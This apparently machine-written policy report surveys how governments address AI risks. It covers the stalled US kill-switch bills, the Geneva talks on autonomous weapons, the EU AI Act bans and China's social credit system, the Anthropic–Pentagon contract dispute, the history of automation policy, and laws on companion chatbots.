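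The vision of a race probably restricted the options more. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September, after telling the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme" to control AI. If AI is a race, a pause lets China get ahead, so people reject proposals to slow down before examining the details. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress should not "smother American innovation". In mid-September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted three AI bills, none with a timetable for a vote. None had become law by early December. Party loyalty, lobbying and the coming elections also stood in the way of the bills.

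### The decision in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments at the Geneva weapons talks agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to the Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draw up a text, but governments did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

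The diplomatic calendar may explain the timing of this step. The experts' group had to report to a review conference that meets only every five years, so diplomats had to agree on something by then or admit failure. The "killer robots" slogan can't explain the timing, because thirteen years of such talk had not produced this step. The break-ins of 2026 are not an obvious cause either, because they involved software agents, not weapons. The talks also work by consensus, so one determined government can hold up the rest, however frightened the public is elsewhere.

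Imagery could matter more once negotiators begin drafting. Those who picture a robot turning on its makers will want to ban weapons that nobody can predict or switch off, while those who picture a machine guardian will want to permit any weapon that hits its targets accurately. Either group could overlook a system in which a person formally makes every decision. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza often spent about 20 seconds approving a target suggested by a program called Lavender. Israel's military said its analysts check targets independently. If the report is right, a rule requiring only human approval would have allowed the practice.

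## Surveillance, job loss and dependence in law and policy

The European Union already bans several kinds of AI surveillance, while diplomats in Geneva have two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons. The bans are part of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. They took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover.

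### What the AI Act bans

Four of the AI Act's bans cover practices similar to those in the surveillance stories. The table below simplifies the wording in force since July 2026, as given in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

| Banned | Still legal |
|---|---|
| Social scoring: rating people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | Lawful ratings for a specific purpose, such as some credit scoring |
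| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Helping officers assess a suspect whom verifiable facts already link to a crime |
| Building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras | Targeted collection |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searching for missing people and certain victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

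The word "solely" weakens the ban on crime prediction. Police can probably still legally combine a risk score with their own evidence, or use a program that predicts which streets will have burglaries. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, and most secret police forces would describe their work as national security.

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. A spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, told Euronews (2025) that the legality would depend on whether police identified faces in real time or afterwards. In ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025), three campaign groups argued that Hungary's use was in real time and called for legal action against the government.

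The distinction between immediate and later identification hardly matters to someone deciding whether to march, because a fine that arrives a month later deters as well as one that arrives the next day. The Act classes later identification as high-risk and regulates it without banning it. Those rules were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them by 16 months. The same law did not roll back any rules already in force and raised the number of bans from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes.

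Enforcement has barely begun. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026).

### Chinese social credit and "Nosedive"

The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, banned some social scoring and some live face recognition. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the bans on individual crime prediction and on face databases came later, and credits campaign groups with an important role in protecting fundamental rights. The later bans addressed practices that already existed. The American company Clearview AI, for example, had collected billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a tool for searching them. The best-known example of social scoring was a Chinese system that did not exist in the form most people imagined.

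In 2014 China's government published a plan for a "social credit system", meant to make people and companies keep their promises and obey regulations. Many Western reports treated at least three separate schemes as one, and described a single score for every citizen, calculated from purchases, friendships and political opinions. Chinese courts keep a blacklist of people who have not paid court-ordered debts. Some towns, such as Rongcheng in Shandong province, gave residents points for good conduct. And Sesame Credit, a private and voluntary product from an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, scored its users from 350 to 950.

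The Black Mirror episode "Nosedive" came out in October 2016, as reports about China's social credit plan were spreading in the English-language press, and journalists soon used it to explain the plan. Specialists objected to the comparison. Vincent Brussee, a researcher on China, titled his 2021 Foreign Policy article "China's Social Credit System Is Actually Quite Boring" because most of the system concerns whether businesses comply with regulations.

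The real system can still be harsh. In 2018 the Chinese authorities blocked 17.5 million attempts by blacklisted people to buy plane tickets. Lacie is refused a seat because strangers dislike her, while a Chinese debtor is usually refused one because of a court judgment.

The Commission got the idea of banning citizen scoring from an expert group it had appointed. In 2019 the group listed such scoring among its main concerns about AI, then recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring. It mentioned school marks and driving licences as milder kinds. When the Commission proposed the ban two years later, press reports compared the scoring it would outlaw to China's system.

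Recital 31 of the Act justifies the ban by referring to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to someone's behaviour. The Act mentions neither China nor any work of fiction. American politicians have been less restrained. In 2018 Mike Pence, then vice president, said that China was building "an Orwellian system" to control almost every part of life. The inaccurate picture was therefore in circulation while the Europeans were drafting the Act, but no document shows that it, or "Nosedive", produced the ban.

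The ban fits the episode better than it fits China's system. Its first test, bad treatment in an unrelated setting, matches the airline that turns Lacie away because of a few bad encounters elsewhere. But the Act covers only AI systems. The app in "Nosedive" might fall outside the ban because averaging star ratings is simple arithmetic, and a court's list of debtors almost certainly would too.

The rule may be more useful against ordinary companies. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* cites the Commission's example of an insurer that uses people's spending records to decide who can have life insurance. A mistaken idea of China may have helped produce a sensible European rule. That mistaken idea also let Europeans treat scoring as a foreign practice while Dutch officials were using risk scores to pursue innocent parents.

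### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Congress has passed no comparable ban, and in 2026 an American dispute over AI surveillance centered on the terms of a contract. The facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, agencies can legally buy location records, and they could use a model to combine millions of them into individual profiles without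 breaking any law written with human analysts in mind.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He called their concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it.

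On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it, and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage anything. Hegseth had also contradicted himself by treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in one threat and as essential to it in another. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal and reported that the company was fighting a second designation in another court.

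The ruling protects a company's right to object to surveillance but doesn't restrict surveillance itself. The department can still choose another supplier, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. The clause Anthropic defended was also weak, because the company can't see how the department uses Claude and has no technical means of stopping it. A statute limiting surveillance would bind every supplier and agency.

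Fiction appears in this record only in the choice of words. In a January essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", but the essay opens with *Contact*, a film about meeting aliens. Lin used the word "Orwellian" in an earlier ruling, echoed in the title of the forum post *When the Court Said Orwellian*. She applied it to the idea that the government could brand a company a saboteur for disagreeing, not to the surveillance.

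### The automation scare of the 1960s

Americans have debated mass automation nationally before. In March 1964 a group of activists, economists and scientists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were in weapons, civil rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machines. The group argued that cybernation would allow almost unlimited production with very few workers, so jobs could no longer be the way most people got an income. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

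*Player Piano* had described such an economy twelve years earlier, and both the novel and the politics drew on the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Vonnegut's hero cites Wiener by name. In 1949 Wiener warned Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, that automatic factories would cause mass unemployment. Reuther later served with the economist Robert Solow and the head of IBM on the commission that Congress created in August 1964 to study automation.

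In its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission tested the fear against statistics. If machines were making workers unnecessary, output per hour should have risen sharply. It had grown by about 3% a year since the war, compared with about 2% in earlier decades, a modest acceleration. The commission blamed unemployment mainly on demand that had grown too slowly. If output per hour rises by 3% a year and the number of people wanting work by 1.5%, total output has to grow by about 4.5% a year to keep unemployment steady. Slower growth raises unemployment even without unusual advances in technology.

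Unemployment fell from 5.4% in the month of the memorandum to 3.8% in February 1966, helped by a large tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War. The fall supported the commission and showed that "The Triple Revolution" had treated a slump as the start of a new era.

Even so, the commission proposed half a million public service jobs and asked Congress to study a minimum income. The House of Representatives passed a limited version of an income guarantee in 1970, but the Senate never approved it. The commission's tests are still good, but its reassurance applied to machines that could not learn the new jobs that growth created.

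### Counting lost jobs, and taxing the machines

Most of the recent measures on automation collect information. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who announce mass layoffs to say whether automation was a cause. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of about 160 companies had ticked the box for automation. Some may have feared bad publicity, and others may not have known how much AI had contributed. If Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right that AI is reducing the hiring of beginners, the form will also miss that effect, because firms that simply stop hiring have no layoffs to report.

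A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would fix part of this by requiring large companies to report every quarter on jobs that AI had eliminated or created, and on vacancies left unfilled because of it. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 also favoured research and retraining. Reports wouldn't replace lost wages, but without them, governments could repeat the mistake of 1964 or make the opposite one.

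Proposals to redistribute money have made less progress. In October 2025 Bernie Sanders's Senate staff recommended a tax on robots and a 32-hour week, and warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They got that number by asking ChatGPT to rate occupations, so it is a poor basis for a tax. A robot tax also needs a definition of a robot, which is harder to write when companies replace workers with a chatbot subscription. Taxing the computation that AI uses would avoid that problem, but the tax might also fall on hospitals that use AI to find more tumours.

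The European Parliament considered similar ideas in a 2017 resolution on robots and the law. Its opening paragraph mentions Frankenstein's monster, the Golem of Prague and the robots of Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, and a later one discusses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. However, members voted to remove passages that had raised a robot tax and a basic income as measures for workers displaced by robots.

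A tax that pays for income support addresses only one of the three losses. A shorter working week might do more for standing, because it spreads the remaining work among more people, provided there is enough to share.

### The pope on work and dependence

Pope Leo XIV has spoken about both lost work and dependence. On 15 May 2026 he signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Church teaching) on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. That day was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII defended fair wages and workers' associations during the industrial revolution, so the date links AI to Catholic teaching on labour. In that tradition, work is part of a person's dignity, so paying idle people an income would not be enough.

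Pope Leo XIV had drawn the parallel in May 2025, soon after his election, when he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. That November he advised young American Catholics to use AI so that they could still think, create and make friends if it disappeared the next day. The characters in Forster's "The Machine Stops" depend too heavily on their machine to do this when it fails.

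Encyclicals do not bind governments, but *Rerum Novarum* slowly affected labour law by encouraging Catholic unions and political parties, which then campaigned for labour legislation.

### Laws about dependence

The clearest laws on dependence deal with AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Since January 2026, California has required their operators to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If operators know a user is under 18, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. A similar New York law, in force since November 2025, requires reminders for adults too. A Senate bill by Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for minors.

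In schools, governments mostly encourage AI. Estonia began giving secondary pupils access to chatbots in 2025, and Trump signed an order that April promoting AI in American classrooms. China promotes it too, but in guidance issued in May 2025 its education ministry told primary schools not to let pupils use open-ended text generators on their own. In Bastani's experiment, pupils who practised with GPT-4 later did worse when they worked alone. That supports some restriction, though the experiment also suggests that a chatbot that gives hints may do little harm.

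Two rules in the AI Act are relevant to adults at work. The first requires people who oversee high-risk systems to understand the danger of relying on them too much and to be able to stop them, but the EU has postponed this duty along with others. The second originally required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Since July 2026, as the Osborne Clarke text shows, companies have only had to take measures to support that understanding, and needn't guarantee any particular level.

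### Why comfort produces so little law

Passive abundance has led to fewer laws than the other scenarios, probably because the harm is slow, people choose it, and nobody is obviously to blame. The victim of a wrongful arrest knows when it happened, objects to it and can sue the police, whereas someone who gradually loses the ability to write without help has no clear date of injury, has no obvious defendant, and may be happy with the product.

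Child protection is a useful test because governments do act there. Children can choose to use a chatbot, but the law doesn't treat their choice as decisive. The cases that led to the companion chatbot laws also involved sudden harm and a company that could be accused of causing it. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and later campaigned for California's law.

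The EU's newest bans fit the same pattern, because the victims never agreed to the harm and the apps that cause it have makers. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that make child abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* reports that the Commission questioned Apple, Google and Meta about such apps on the day the ban took effect.

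Governments can legislate against slow harms. In December 2025 Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms, largely because of harms that build up over years and that researchers still dispute. Governments also heavily regulate smoking, which adults choose and which does its harm slowly, but they did so only after researchers had counted the deaths and traced them to tobacco. Nobody has a comparable count for lost skill or purpose, so the lack of measurement may matter as much as the three causes above. The tracking that Critch and Krueger proposed would help to provide those measurements.

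China has gone furthest in treating adult dependence as a problem for the state. Draft rules published in December 2025 would forbid companies to design humanlike chatbots with the aim of replacing social contact or causing addiction. Providers would have to remind users to pause after two hours, and to intervene when users show signs of extreme emotion or dependence. These rules would guard against the dependence pictured in *WALL-E*, but they would also add to the kind of surveillance pictured in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, because companies would have to monitor the feelings of people whose messages the government already reads.

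Financial regulators have come closer to addressing the dependence Forster described, without that drawback. Since January 2025, EU rules have required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports a critical function, and to test their ability to recover from failures. The rules cover AI only as one kind of software among many. Legislators could agree on them because when a bank's systems stop working, its customers are harmed the same day and the harm can easily be traced to that bank.
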